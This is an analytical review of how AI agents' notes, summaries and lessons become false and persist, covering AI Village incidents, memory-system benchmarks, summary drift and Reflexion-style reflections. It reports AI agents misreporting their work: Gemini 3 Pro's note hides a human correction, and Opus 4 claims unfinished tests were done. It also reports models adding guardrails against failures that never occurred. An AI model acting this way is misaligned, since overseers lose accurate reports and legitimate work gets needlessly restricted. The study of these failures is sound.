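Gemini 2.5 Pro's troubles in the Village have lasted longer. In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to sell merchandise online. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is the model's account of the contest, with corrections by human editors. Gemini describes a "Publish" button that did not respond, a drawing program that kept opening by itself, and a password manager that blocked a sign-up form. The editors explain that Gemini caused most of these problems by clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly, although its terminal did have a real fault at one point.

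Gemini recorded the supposed bugs in its memory, and Tekofsky suggests that this led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too. If so, each misclick it recorded as a bug made it more likely to misread the next one. But Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same. The Village has no fresh copy to compare, because it runs one copy of each model with one set of notes.

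Gemini 3 Pro, which arrived later with its own notes, also reported its errors as bugs. Gemini models may tend to do this in general, but Gemini 3 Pro may also have picked it up from its predecessor, since the two shared a chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how such beliefs spread in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. They are regular viewers with no connection to the project, and they say their account is not rigorous. They watched Gemini 2.5 Pro lead the other agents through a week of debugging in which the group documented 26 bugs. The Claude models gradually stopped attempting some tasks because they believed their environment was broken.

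When a staff member explained that the problems were mainly user error, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and described its catalog of failures in its notes as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Gemini 3 Pro instead asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the bugs could not be reproduced, it wrote in its notes that it had disproved them through its own careful testing, and did not mention the staff member. The note was correct about the bugs but gave a false account of how Gemini had found out. An agent that later read it would have more reason to trust its own testing, and no record that it had needed correcting.

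By 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was blaming more than bugs for its problems. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes a manifesto in which it logged "irrefutable proof" that a hostile intelligence was working through its computer. In June, the staff asked the other agents to help. According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, Gemini ran two ordinary network tests, fetching something from the internet and doing a trial installation of some software. Both worked, which led it to formally withdraw the claim that an adversary was blocking its connection.

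Gemini's notes still contained the correction a week later. It started working on its assigned goals again, but was no better at them than before, and now blamed everything on bugs instead of an adversary. Correcting the notes removed one false explanation but didn't stop the misclicks, so Gemini still needed another way to explain what was going wrong.

Some of Gemini's repetition did not depend on a false belief. The machine-written profile in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes Gemini posting hundreds of nearly identical messages about waiting, and sometimes correctly observing that it was in a loop.

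In a milder case from 2026, a note went wrong when the agent rewrote it. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes an odd entry in the notes of a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The entry was a long list of discussion threads that Gemini had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The staff found a sensible explanation in the earlier version. Gemini had noticed that agents on a social site were talking to themselves in circles, and had listed the threads so that it wouldn't waste time on them. The frightening reason appeared when Gemini compressed its notes. The instruction itself stayed the same, so the change would have been hard to spot from Gemini's actions alone.

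### Error messages retold as news

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant in daily use that sent its owner digests and answered messages through chat apps. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs and kept a knowledge base of more than 1,100 notes. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check reported no problems.

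Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by how the failure escaped notice. One incident came from quirks of the operating system, and four came from wrong assumptions in the design. In five, some part of the software suppressed the error or removed the information about its cause. Eight involved a skipped operational step or a faulty diagnostic tool. In the last four, which Wu considers the most dangerous class, the system turned a failure into a believable false statement.

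| What happened inside the system | What the user received |
|---|---|
| Error messages from a failed step entered a cache of research material. | An analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the model had made up |
| The software saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. | Instructions to change the computer's disk-access settings, in reply to an unrelated question 36 minutes later |
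| A model call failed, and a fallback script printed leftover headings. The status file still recorded that a model had done the work. | A weekly review with no real content, which looked plausible enough to pass for weeks |
| A list of relevant research papers went into a prompt with no label explaining why it was there. | News of a software release that had not happened |

The first incident began with one malformed character in scraped text. The character cut a request short, and the server replied with an error. A logging function wrote that error to the channel the program used for its results, so the next step saved it as research material. The model was instructed to find themes across the material and identified one in the error codes. Wu added several defenses, the most important of which was sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

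Wu says that in all four cases the model did what it was trained to do with the polluted text it received. That fits three of the cases, but in the other, the weekly review, the model call had failed and an ordinary script produced the empty text, as Wu acknowledges elsewhere in the study.

None of the four errors started in a note that the agent had written for itself. Ordinary software put the error messages in the cache and the alert in the chat history, and the list of papers was accurate. Wu's accounts also stop at the false message to the user, so they don't show whether it affected later work. They are good evidence that a model will build a confident story from whatever its store contains, but weak evidence that errors in an agent's own notes reinforce themselves.

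One incident in another class did involve the agent's own notes. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The note may have been true, but the agent didn't know that the software reserved this file for a special purpose. Any text in it switched on a mode in which the model answered with a short code if nothing needed attention, and the software removed that code before sending the reply. As a result, the user got no answer to any message for 13 hours.

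People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of them, partly because any fault the tests caught would not have become a silent incident. Wu and Claude, the project's coding agent, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The count also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### Unfinished work recorded as done

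Anthropic advises testing features before ticking them off in a progress file, which implies that coding agents would otherwise tick them off too early. Some agents in the Village appear to do this. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and merges code for the group's projects, and the machine-written profile in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls it the agent most likely to announce success slightly early. Neither source describes a later session that built on a false claim, so they show how such a claim could get into a progress file but not what happens afterwards.

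Wu's project, which Claude helped to build, shows that a false record of completion can last a long time. One new job was written, tested, listed in the registry and deployed, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. The tool for installing the schedule could report success even when the system had rejected the installation.

The project's safety checks had a similar fault. For months, 67 of them passed every time because the program looked for their code in the wrong field, found nothing, and ran empty code instead. Wu's rule was to test each new check by deliberately breaking the thing it was meant to protect. One of these tests revealed the fault when the check still passed.

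## How false facts get into notes and survive rewriting

Many of the false notes in these cases made simple factual claims, such as that Claude had cleared a cave, that a mailing list existed, or that a meeting had taken place. An agent can get facts like these wrong just by misreading a screen or shortening a sentence, whereas a wrong diagnosis after a failure involves a judgment about causes.

Most measurements of such errors come from chat assistants. In a memory system such as Mem0 or MemOS, a language model reads each conversation with a user, picks out facts worth keeping, and stores them as short notes for later conversations. Researchers can then check the notes against the conversation. Agents write notes in much the same way, but their notes have more influence on what they see next.

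### Misreading, inventing and guessing

The model may misread its input. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who said that a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system wrote "Dislikes parrots". *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous distortion, in which a user mentions a shellfish allergy and an EpiPen, and the system notes that they are mildly sensitive to shellfish.

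An invented entry has no basis in the conversation, like a note about the user's job at Google when the user never mentioned a job. Sometimes the invention starts with something the assistant said. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant recalled that the user's friends Linda and Mark had supported the user. The user thanked it and talked about Linda and Joseph. The system recorded the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user, listing Mark as the friend.

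The model can also store an inference as if someone had stated it. For example, a user says "I've been stressed at work lately", and the note reads "User has anxiety disorder". Ha and colleagues wrote this example for the instructions they gave to a model that classified errors, so it is not an observed case. Such notes are hard to catch because someone who checks one against the conversation will find a related remark and may not notice how far the note goes beyond it.

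### How a qualifier disappears

A model can write a false note just by leaving out a word such as "might". Suppose an agent that arranges deliveries reads a message from a colleague named Sam, and its harness then asks it for a new summary three times.

| Version | Text | What the rewrite left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's message | "The office might be closed this Friday, but I haven't checked." | |
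| First summary | "Sam: office might be closed this Friday." | Sam hadn't checked |
| Second summary | "Office closed this Friday." | "Might", and the fact that it came from Sam |
| Third summary | "Office closed Fridays." | It was about one particular Friday |

The agent now has a rule that Sam never stated, even though each version looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before it. If the agent stops sending deliveries on Fridays, it won't find out that the office is open. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the same drift with a user's mild preference, which becomes stronger with each rewrite until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

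Summaries lose qualifiers because developers judge them by their length, their speed and whether they help the model answer questions. According to *FACTWASH* (2026), a summary can do well on all three measures even if it omits who made a claim and how sure they were. Storing the summary makes the loss permanent, because the note outlasts the conversation that could have been used to correct it.

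How often notes lose their qualifiers depends on the source. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 55% of notes based on hearsay in conversation lost them, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. It also depends on how much the model has to cut. In Kwon's first attempt at an experiment, the model kept every qualifier because the input was a single short sentence and the "compressed" version came out longer.

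The later experiment used much tighter limits, requiring eight notes to fit into 25 or 12 words. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the uncertainty either in brackets after the claim or in a separate labelled field, such as a certainty field.

| Model | Kept the qualifier when in brackets | Kept it when in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

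Making the bracketed text longer did not help, so length alone did not explain the advantage. Labels helped both models, but under this much pressure Haiku still lost most of the qualifiers. Kwon had also asked the model to put missing qualifiers back into its notes before compressing them. It did so in eight of ten notes, usually in brackets, but the next compression removed the qualifiers again, so the final result did not change for any of them.

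A note's wording affects how an agent acts on it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested five models that controlled access to a system. Kwon told them that a user named Alice was an administrator, when she only had permission to view things. When the note stated this flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When the note included "probably", the two Claude models wrongly granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. The scenarios were small and hand-built, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real deployments. But the results suggest that removing "probably" can lead an agent to act on a note it would otherwise have doubted.

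### Updates that leave the old fact in place

A note can also go out of date. Ha and colleagues give the example of a user who says they live in Berlin and later says they have moved to Amsterdam. The system might keep only Berlin, merge the two into something that was never true, or store both. If it stores goal weights of both 70 kg and 80 kg, the model may retrieve both and use the wrong one.

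A correction may never reach the system. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator. When a later message in the same conversation said she had lost that role, both products corrected the note, and the agent granted her nothing it shouldn't have. But when she lost the role outside the recorded conversation, both products' notes still confidently stated that she had been promoted, with nothing to mark this as old. Without any attacker involved, the agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's. Each figure comes from only 16 requests, but the contrast between the two cases is clear.

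### Error rates in HaluMem

Chen and colleagues measured how often several of these failures occur. They built a set of conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, whose jobs, health and tastes change over many years. The conversations contain 14,948 facts that a system should record. Eight people checked about half the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

The benchmark tests memory systems on three tasks. In extraction, the system has to record the right facts and no false ones. In updating, it has to revise a note when a fact changes. In question answering, GPT-4o answers 3,467 questions using notes that the system retrieves. GPT-4o also judges the results. The table gives the results for six memory systems on the shorter of the benchmark's two versions.

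| System | Facts recorded | Accuracy of notes | Updates missed | Questions answered falsely | Questions unanswered for lack of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 74% | 19% | 28% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 75% | 19% | 26% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 94% | 30% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 82% | 22% | 24% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 52% | 22% | 23% |

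The low accuracy figures come mainly from notes the systems did not need to write. Notes that matched a fact on the reference list were 86–92% accurate. The published counts imply that the remaining notes received only about 4–15% of the available score.

Systems that recorded more facts also recorded more of the assistant's mistakes. The conversations include false statements that the assistant makes and the user does not confirm. MemOS recorded the most true facts but left out only 45% of these false statements. Memobase left out 81%, but it recorded very little overall.

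Errors in extraction lead to errors in updating, because a system cannot revise a note it never wrote. Chen and colleagues think this is the main reason for the missed updates. All six systems made false updates in fewer than 2% of cases, but this is less reassuring than it looks because few facts reached the stage where a system could update them wrongly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors then accumulate and spread into the answers, because the systems that did best at extraction and updating also answered best. But they compared only a handful of systems, and the best was MemOS, which several of them helped to develop. The second version of the benchmark is a better test because it gives the same systems the same users and questions but adds a lot of irrelevant conversation.

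On this longer version, Mem0 recorded only 3% of the facts, down from 43%. The missing notes mostly led to missing answers. The share of questions it could not answer for lack of notes rose from 28% to 55%, while its share of false answers fell slightly. Supermemory wrote more than three times as many notes as it had on the shorter version, and their accuracy fell from 61% to 30%, yet its share of false answers stayed at 22%. A false note does no harm in question answering until the system retrieves it, and the extra notes probably concerned the irrelevant conversations, so the system had little reason to retrieve them for these questions.

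*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) also finds that a wrong note can be worse than none. In an arithmetic test, a Llama model and a Grok model both declined to answer when their memory was empty. When they had a compressed memory that kept a wrong result but not the numbers behind it, Llama gave a confident wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok did so 57% of the time. All of Grok's wrong answers were the exact value in the note.

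### Tracing wrong answers to the notes

Ha and colleagues took 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given about LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, and had GPT-5.2 trace each to the earliest stage that failed. The stages were writing the notes, retrieving them, and composing an answer from them. People who checked the detailed labels agreed with 93% of them.

When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the system's errors arose when it retrieved notes. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the system should have said so, 97.7% arose when it wrote them. Ha and colleagues divide writing failures into five classes. For questions with an answer, the system may have failed to record the fact, distorted it, or failed to update it. For questions without one, it may have invented an entry or stored an unjustified inference.

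The 97.7% figure probably overstates the role of false notes. For questions without an answer, GPT-5.2 first judged whether any stored note could plausibly have led to the false answer. If so, it counted the error as a writing failure and classified it as either an invented entry or an unjustified inference. An error could therefore count as a writing failure even if the note was true and the answering model read too much into it.

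Ha and colleagues argue that many errors happen because systems mix different kinds of notes. Suppose a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A system might turn this event into a general fact that ibuprofen is good for headaches, and leave out the warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. Their system, MemGuard (which shares its name with another system for protecting agents' notes), stores facts, events and routines separately. It divides a conversation into small notes, gives each one a type and a date, and checks once for anything it missed. It compares each new note only with existing notes of the same type, and links related notes of different types.

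On the shorter version of HaluMem, MemGuard's notes were 89.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system. However, the two results used different models to write the notes and different models to judge them. Ha and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, while the others used GPT-4o, which they call stronger. But when they ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its accuracy was 74.5%, so more than half of its lead disappeared.

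MemGuard also made 71% of the updates correctly, against 62% for MemOS, but answered fewer questions correctly (60% against 67%). It took almost 18 seconds on average to write ten notes, compared with about a fifth of a second for MemOS. Under MemGuard's instructions, the model should add a new note when it's unclear whether to update an existing one. This allows some duplication but avoids overwriting something that was true at the time.

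Models are poor at catching a false note just before they store it. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), 78 of 391 notes had no support in the conversation history or contradicted it. A Qwen model that checked the notes accepted 77–85% of those 78, depending on how much of the history it saw and how it checked them.

### Writing each summary from the last one

An agent that keeps a running summary rewrites all of it each time, instead of correcting one note at a time. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, study agents that do this after every step:

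$$p_t = f_\theta(g, p_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The model $f_\theta$ writes the new summary $p_t$ from the current subtask $g$, the previous summary $p_{t-1}$, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and the latest observation $o_t$. Anything that happened earlier can reach the new summary only through the previous one.

Most observations are unrelated to most of what is in the summary. If the agent picked up a key ten steps ago and now sees a corridor, a good summary still mentions the key. The model therefore has to copy old claims forward without new evidence, and it can copy false claims in the same way. Choi and colleagues call the persistence of a false claim from the previous summary self-consistency bias. The term excludes mistakes that first appear in the new summary, because they have a different cause.

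A false claim from an earlier summary may remain even after the agent sees clear evidence against it. In one run, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and included a claim that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary had the correct location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim remained through several more rewrites, even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. It then became vague and finally disappeared without being corrected. The recorded location later became wrong again. Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows that the bias can occur but not how often.

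An improvement might appear at three levels: representation, where the model's internal state retains more useful information about the past; generated memory, where its summaries contain fewer inherited errors while keeping the true facts; and decisions, where the agent chooses better actions. A gain at one level does not guarantee a gain at the next. An agent that forgot everything would have no self-consistency bias but would also lose facts it needed.

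Choi and colleagues tested four additions to training. The basic method was behavioral cloning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Each addition contributes its own penalty $L$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}} + \lambda_{\text{PP}}L_{\text{PP}} + \lambda_{\text{SA}}L_{\text{SA}} + \lambda_{\text{US}}L_{\text{US}}$$

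Update Stability (US) is the one aimed most directly at inherited errors. During training, the software alters the previous summary by deleting, replacing or inserting a statement, then measures how much this changes the model's internal representation of the next one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert q_t - \tilde{q}_t \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(p^\star_{t-1}) - \phi(\tilde{p}_{t-1}) \rVert_2 + \delta}$$

The numerator is the distance between the representations produced from the original summary ($q_t$) and the altered one ($\tilde{q}_t$). The denominator is the distance between the vectors that a separate model $\phi$ computes for the two summaries, plus a small constant $\delta$ to avoid dividing by zero. The penalty is $\max(0, \rho_t - 1)^2$, so it applies only when the representations are further apart than the summary vectors.

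The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on tasks that were not part of its training. ScienceWorld has science experiments in a text-based world, and ALFWorld has household tasks.

| Training | What the addition encourages | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning (BC) only | | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| Reward Preservation (RP) | Predicting whether the last action finished the subtask, was invalid, or neither | 49.0 | 95.5% |
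| Predictive Preservation (PP) | Predicting the next observation and summary | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Semantic Anchoring (SA) | Matching the meaning of a reference summary | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| Update Stability (US) | Reacting less to changes in the previous summary | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| All four | | 47.7 | 91.8% |

Reward Preservation did best and remained best after a further stage of reinforcement learning. But the differences on ALFWorld are small. In a single training run, Reward Preservation succeeded on four more of the 134 tasks than behavioral cloning did. With a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, Update Stability did no better than behavioral cloning on the unseen tasks.

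These scores measure the performance of the whole agent. The same trained model writes the summaries and chooses the actions, so a better score could come from better actions even if the summaries are as false as before. Choi and colleagues did not measure whether any of the additions reduced self-consistency bias.

It is also uncertain whether errors multiply over many rewrites. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that they will if the system does not keep the original text, and that the error on the final task will grow faster than the number of summaries. The reasoning is that each summary loses information the next cannot recover, and that a stored mistake affects what the next summary includes.

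*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) provides some evidence that repeated rewriting does not make false notes build up in one system. The system reorganized its notes on each of nine conversations 20 times in a row, and the hallucination rate among the notes it generated went from 26.6% to 24.7%. However, it lost rare facts, and the quality of its answers fell by roughly an eighth. No agent acted on the notes between rounds, so the test covered only part of the feedback loop. A steady rate is also consistent with many of the same false notes surviving every round.

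A summary can lose a true fact because of where the fact appears in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a line about a user's favorite skincare brand through one agent's summaries. In session 8, the line was 40% of the way through the text. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was near the end. Over the next five sessions, the summaries exceeded their word limit and the software cut text from the end, so a false line near the beginning would have survived. By session 50, the only remaining mention of skincare was that the user's niece drank 2,825 milliliters a day for her skin.

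## How agents draw wrong lessons from success and failure

To write a lesson, an agent has to decide why an attempt succeeded or failed, and even an accurate record often doesn't show that.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to put a clean mug in a coffee machine, and the environment then reports a failure. The agent may have picked up the wrong object, skipped the washing, or stood in the wrong place at the last step, but the report is the same in every case. It carries at most one bit of information, whereas identifying which of 30 equally likely steps was at fault takes almost five ($\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$). Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. A training algorithm can compare thousands of attempts to find which steps tend to go with failure. An agent that writes a lesson after one attempt has nothing to compare it with, so it supplies a plausible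 cause.

Reflexion keeps such diagnoses for further attempts at the same task. ReasoningBank, a 2025 system, also carries lessons over to other tasks and learns from successes as well as failures. When a task ends, a model reads the trajectory and writes up to three short items, each with a title, a description of when to use it, and a few sentences of advice. Before a later task, the software retrieves the most relevant items.

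The model that writes ReasoningBank's lessons gets different instructions for successful and failed attempts. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reproduces the instructions for failures, which tell the model to "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then to write down strategies for preventing the failure. These instructions don't allow for an attempt that failed even though the agent did nothing wrong.

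### Reflections about the wrong task

Dixit and colleagues looked for wrong diagnoses in the public logs of Reflexion experiments. In these runs, GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. It wrote at least one reflection in 50 of them. To find the cases where its reflections had stopped changing, they calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate for each of the 50:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

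Here $M$ is the set of reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots$ on one task, and $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two texts match and equals 1 when they are identical. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call an environment frozen when the rate is 0.5 or more.

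By this measure, 16 of the 50 environments were frozen. The agent wrote 121 reflections in them, and none mentioned the object the task was about. In one environment the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Some of the 121 reflections may not have been false. The test only checks whether a reflection names the right object, so it counts sound advice that omits the object as an error. But Dixit and colleagues identify six environments where the agent had substituted a different object, and in three it had also got the destination wrong.

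The agent needed 7.6 attempts on average in the frozen environments, compared with 1.5 in the others. Bad reflections could be causing the failures, or hard tasks could be causing both the failures and the repetitive reflections. To test which, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen environments and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. In two environments, the agent succeeded on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts before. In the other 14, it failed ten times in a row, so they conclude that these tasks were too hard for it with or without memory.

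With only two environments, luck may explain part of the improvement. The original runs also began with an empty memory, and the agent failed its first attempt in both.

The conclusion about the other 14 is doubtful for a different reason. One table lists how many attempts the original agent needed in each environment, from 2 to 14, but gives its total as 0 of 16 solved. The listed numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. That match would be expected if the agent wrote a reflection after each failure and eventually succeeded. If so, it solved ten of the 14 supposedly impossible tasks within ten attempts when it used its reflections, and none of them without. Its memory might then have been helping, even though the reflections never named the right object.

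Dixit and colleagues blame the wrong diagnoses on pass-or-fail feedback. When the agent wrote code and saw which test had failed, 4 of 23 problems (17%) were frozen, compared with 55 of 67 (82%) in an online shopping task with pass-or-fail feedback. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even with specific feedback, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times for one function and never worked out which input had caused an infinite loop.

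Their fix gives the agent more specific feedback. A short program searches the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating, then lists them in the prompt. The model has to explain each one and write a new plan without inventing its own account of the failure. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10.

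Part of the rise to 86% comes directly from the wording of the new prompt, which states the task at the top and asks for the exact objects by name. With the fix, the agent solved three of the 16 environments, two of which it had already solved without memory. The third task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent had been following a search route for a different room layout, and once it saw the failed action listed, it looked for another lamp. Of the four frozen programming problems, the agent solved two before the fix and two after it, although the paper's text and table differ on which ones.

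GPT-3.5 is also an old model. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the standard Reflexion runs with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object. The newer model still solved only two of the 16 environments, and its reflections were almost as repetitive, with an average rate of 0.53. In one environment, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans, then entered lines from them as if they were actions. The environment returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine attempts.

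### Lessons from bad luck

In ALFWorld, the agent could in principle have found the cause of its failures. But an agent can also make a good decision and fail by chance, in which case the right lesson is to do the same thing next time. Nakayashiki tested whether current models write that lesson and whether they follow a worse one.

The study uses 256 small invented worlds. In each, an agent regularly performs a task, such as sending invoices, with one of two tools that cost the same. A log shows how often each tool worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeds 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In the main condition, the previous run used the better tool and failed with a temporary error. A model reads that run and writes a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions, with two small changes. A new session of the same model then sees the log, the result of the previous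 run and one note, and names the tool it would use first in the next run.

One of the worlds involves a backup. A tool called Ellery had worked in 309 of its last 365 runs (85%), and a tool called Aldous in 196 of 365 (54%). The log also said that failures were independent one-off events. In the previous run, the agent chose Ellery and got an error, and it was not allowed to retry. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson about this, advising the agent to "try the alternate backup tool in the same run" after an error. New sessions of Qwen then chose a tool for the next backup:

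| Note in memory | Tool chosen | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson from the failed run | Aldous | Ellery has just failed, and the guidance is to fall back on the other tool. |
| An irrelevant fact | Ellery | The failure doesn't affect this run, and Ellery has a much better record. |

The model applied the lesson to a new run, though it was about what to do later in the same run. Counting the latest failure would lower Ellery's record only from 84.7% to 84.4%, but the model switched to an alternative that was about 30 percentage points less reliable.

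Nakayashiki ran this test on 11 models and published the analysis plan before collecting the data. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% each with an irrelevant note and with a lesson written after a success.

Seeing a failure might put a model off a tool even without a lesson, so the main measure subtracts that effect:

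$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The first bracket is how much more often models with their own lesson chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success. The second is the same difference for models with an irrelevant note.

Some of these choices were defensible, because only half the logs included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent error could be a sign that the tool had broken. The effect was 18.1 points in those logs and 4.2 points in the logs that included the statement. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how often a lesson produced a clear mistake.

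The models also differed widely around this average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure. The last two columns are for lessons written under changed instructions.

| Model | Lesson, ReasoningBank's instructions | Irrelevant note | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, allowed to change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
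| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

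Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures can't show whether a model did well because it wrote better lessons or because it read them more carefully. Opus 5.5 correctly wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok 4.7 had a similar log in a world about building software, where one tool had worked in 86% of runs and the other in 66%. After one failure, it wrote that a tool's historical success rate "is a weak tie-break, not a health check". This lesson was itself wrong, unlike Qwen's, which was reasonable advice that a later session misapplied.

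A bad lesson can be hard to spot from its wording. Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons but never chose it. Grok chose the worse tool in 10.5% of runs, although none of its lessons mentioned it. Nakayashiki also gave the models a note that ordered them to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed this note in 1,024 answers, but it chose the worse tool in 12.5% of runs after reading a lesson it had written after a failure. A developer who tested Kimi only with planted orders would have wrongly concluded that bad notes did not affect it.

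Lucky successes had no such effect. When the previous run had used the worse tool and happened to succeed, models given the lesson from that run chose the worse tool again 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those given an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool 8 times out of 256 with the lesson and never with the irrelevant note. The models may have avoided the mistake because they could see from the log that the tool was unreliable. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

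One change to the instructions added three sentences that told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This lowered the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change used the same instructions after both successes and failures, and added a sentence inviting the model to report that no change was needed. This lowered the average to 3.1%, though it barely helped Mistral Large 4. Because this change altered two things at once, the added sentence may not account for the whole drop.

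Neither change has been tested on a failure that was informative. A model allowed to change nothing might also write nothing useful when a tool has actually broken. The study covers a single lesson read once, and the models only named a tool without running it. Language models did most of the research, including reviewing the results, and no outside person has assessed the study.

### Repairs for failures that never happened

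Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may cause some of the trouble because they are written as if the agent did something wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an assumption of this kind directly in *Phantom Guardrails*. The model in their experiment edits an agent's harness rather than writing notes, but its job is similar. It reads records of past attempts and decides what to add to keep failures from recurring.

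The records came from a simple board game, and each move was labeled legal or illegal. The model could switch on any of four additions to the harness. One of them blocked "special-rule violations", but the game's software could not produce any. Every move in the main test was legal, so the correct response was to add nothing. A program could check every claimed violation, so the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's judgment about what counted as a real failure.

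Five models did 12 runs each. None of the 60 runs switched on the special-rule guard when the records had no noticeable pattern, but 15 of the 60 did when players in a few of the games happened to move to the same square more than once. The models cited the repeated moves as likely violations, although every one of those moves was labeled legal. Some real board games restrict repeated positions, and the models seem to have carried that rule over.

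Three conditions had to hold for this to happen, and removing any one of them brought the count to zero:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Other regularities, such as moves that shared a column, never led a model to add the guard in 180 runs.
- The model had to be unsure whether it knew all the rules. One sentence saying that the list of rules was complete was enough to stop the error.
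- The instructions had to presuppose a failure. They described the records as "failing games", and the error disappeared when they instead asked for whatever the records warranted.

GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 errors, and two of the five models produced none, so the overall rate of 15 in 60 is a poor guide to how common the error is across models. The effect of the instructions is more informative, because the same models stopped making the error when the wording changed.

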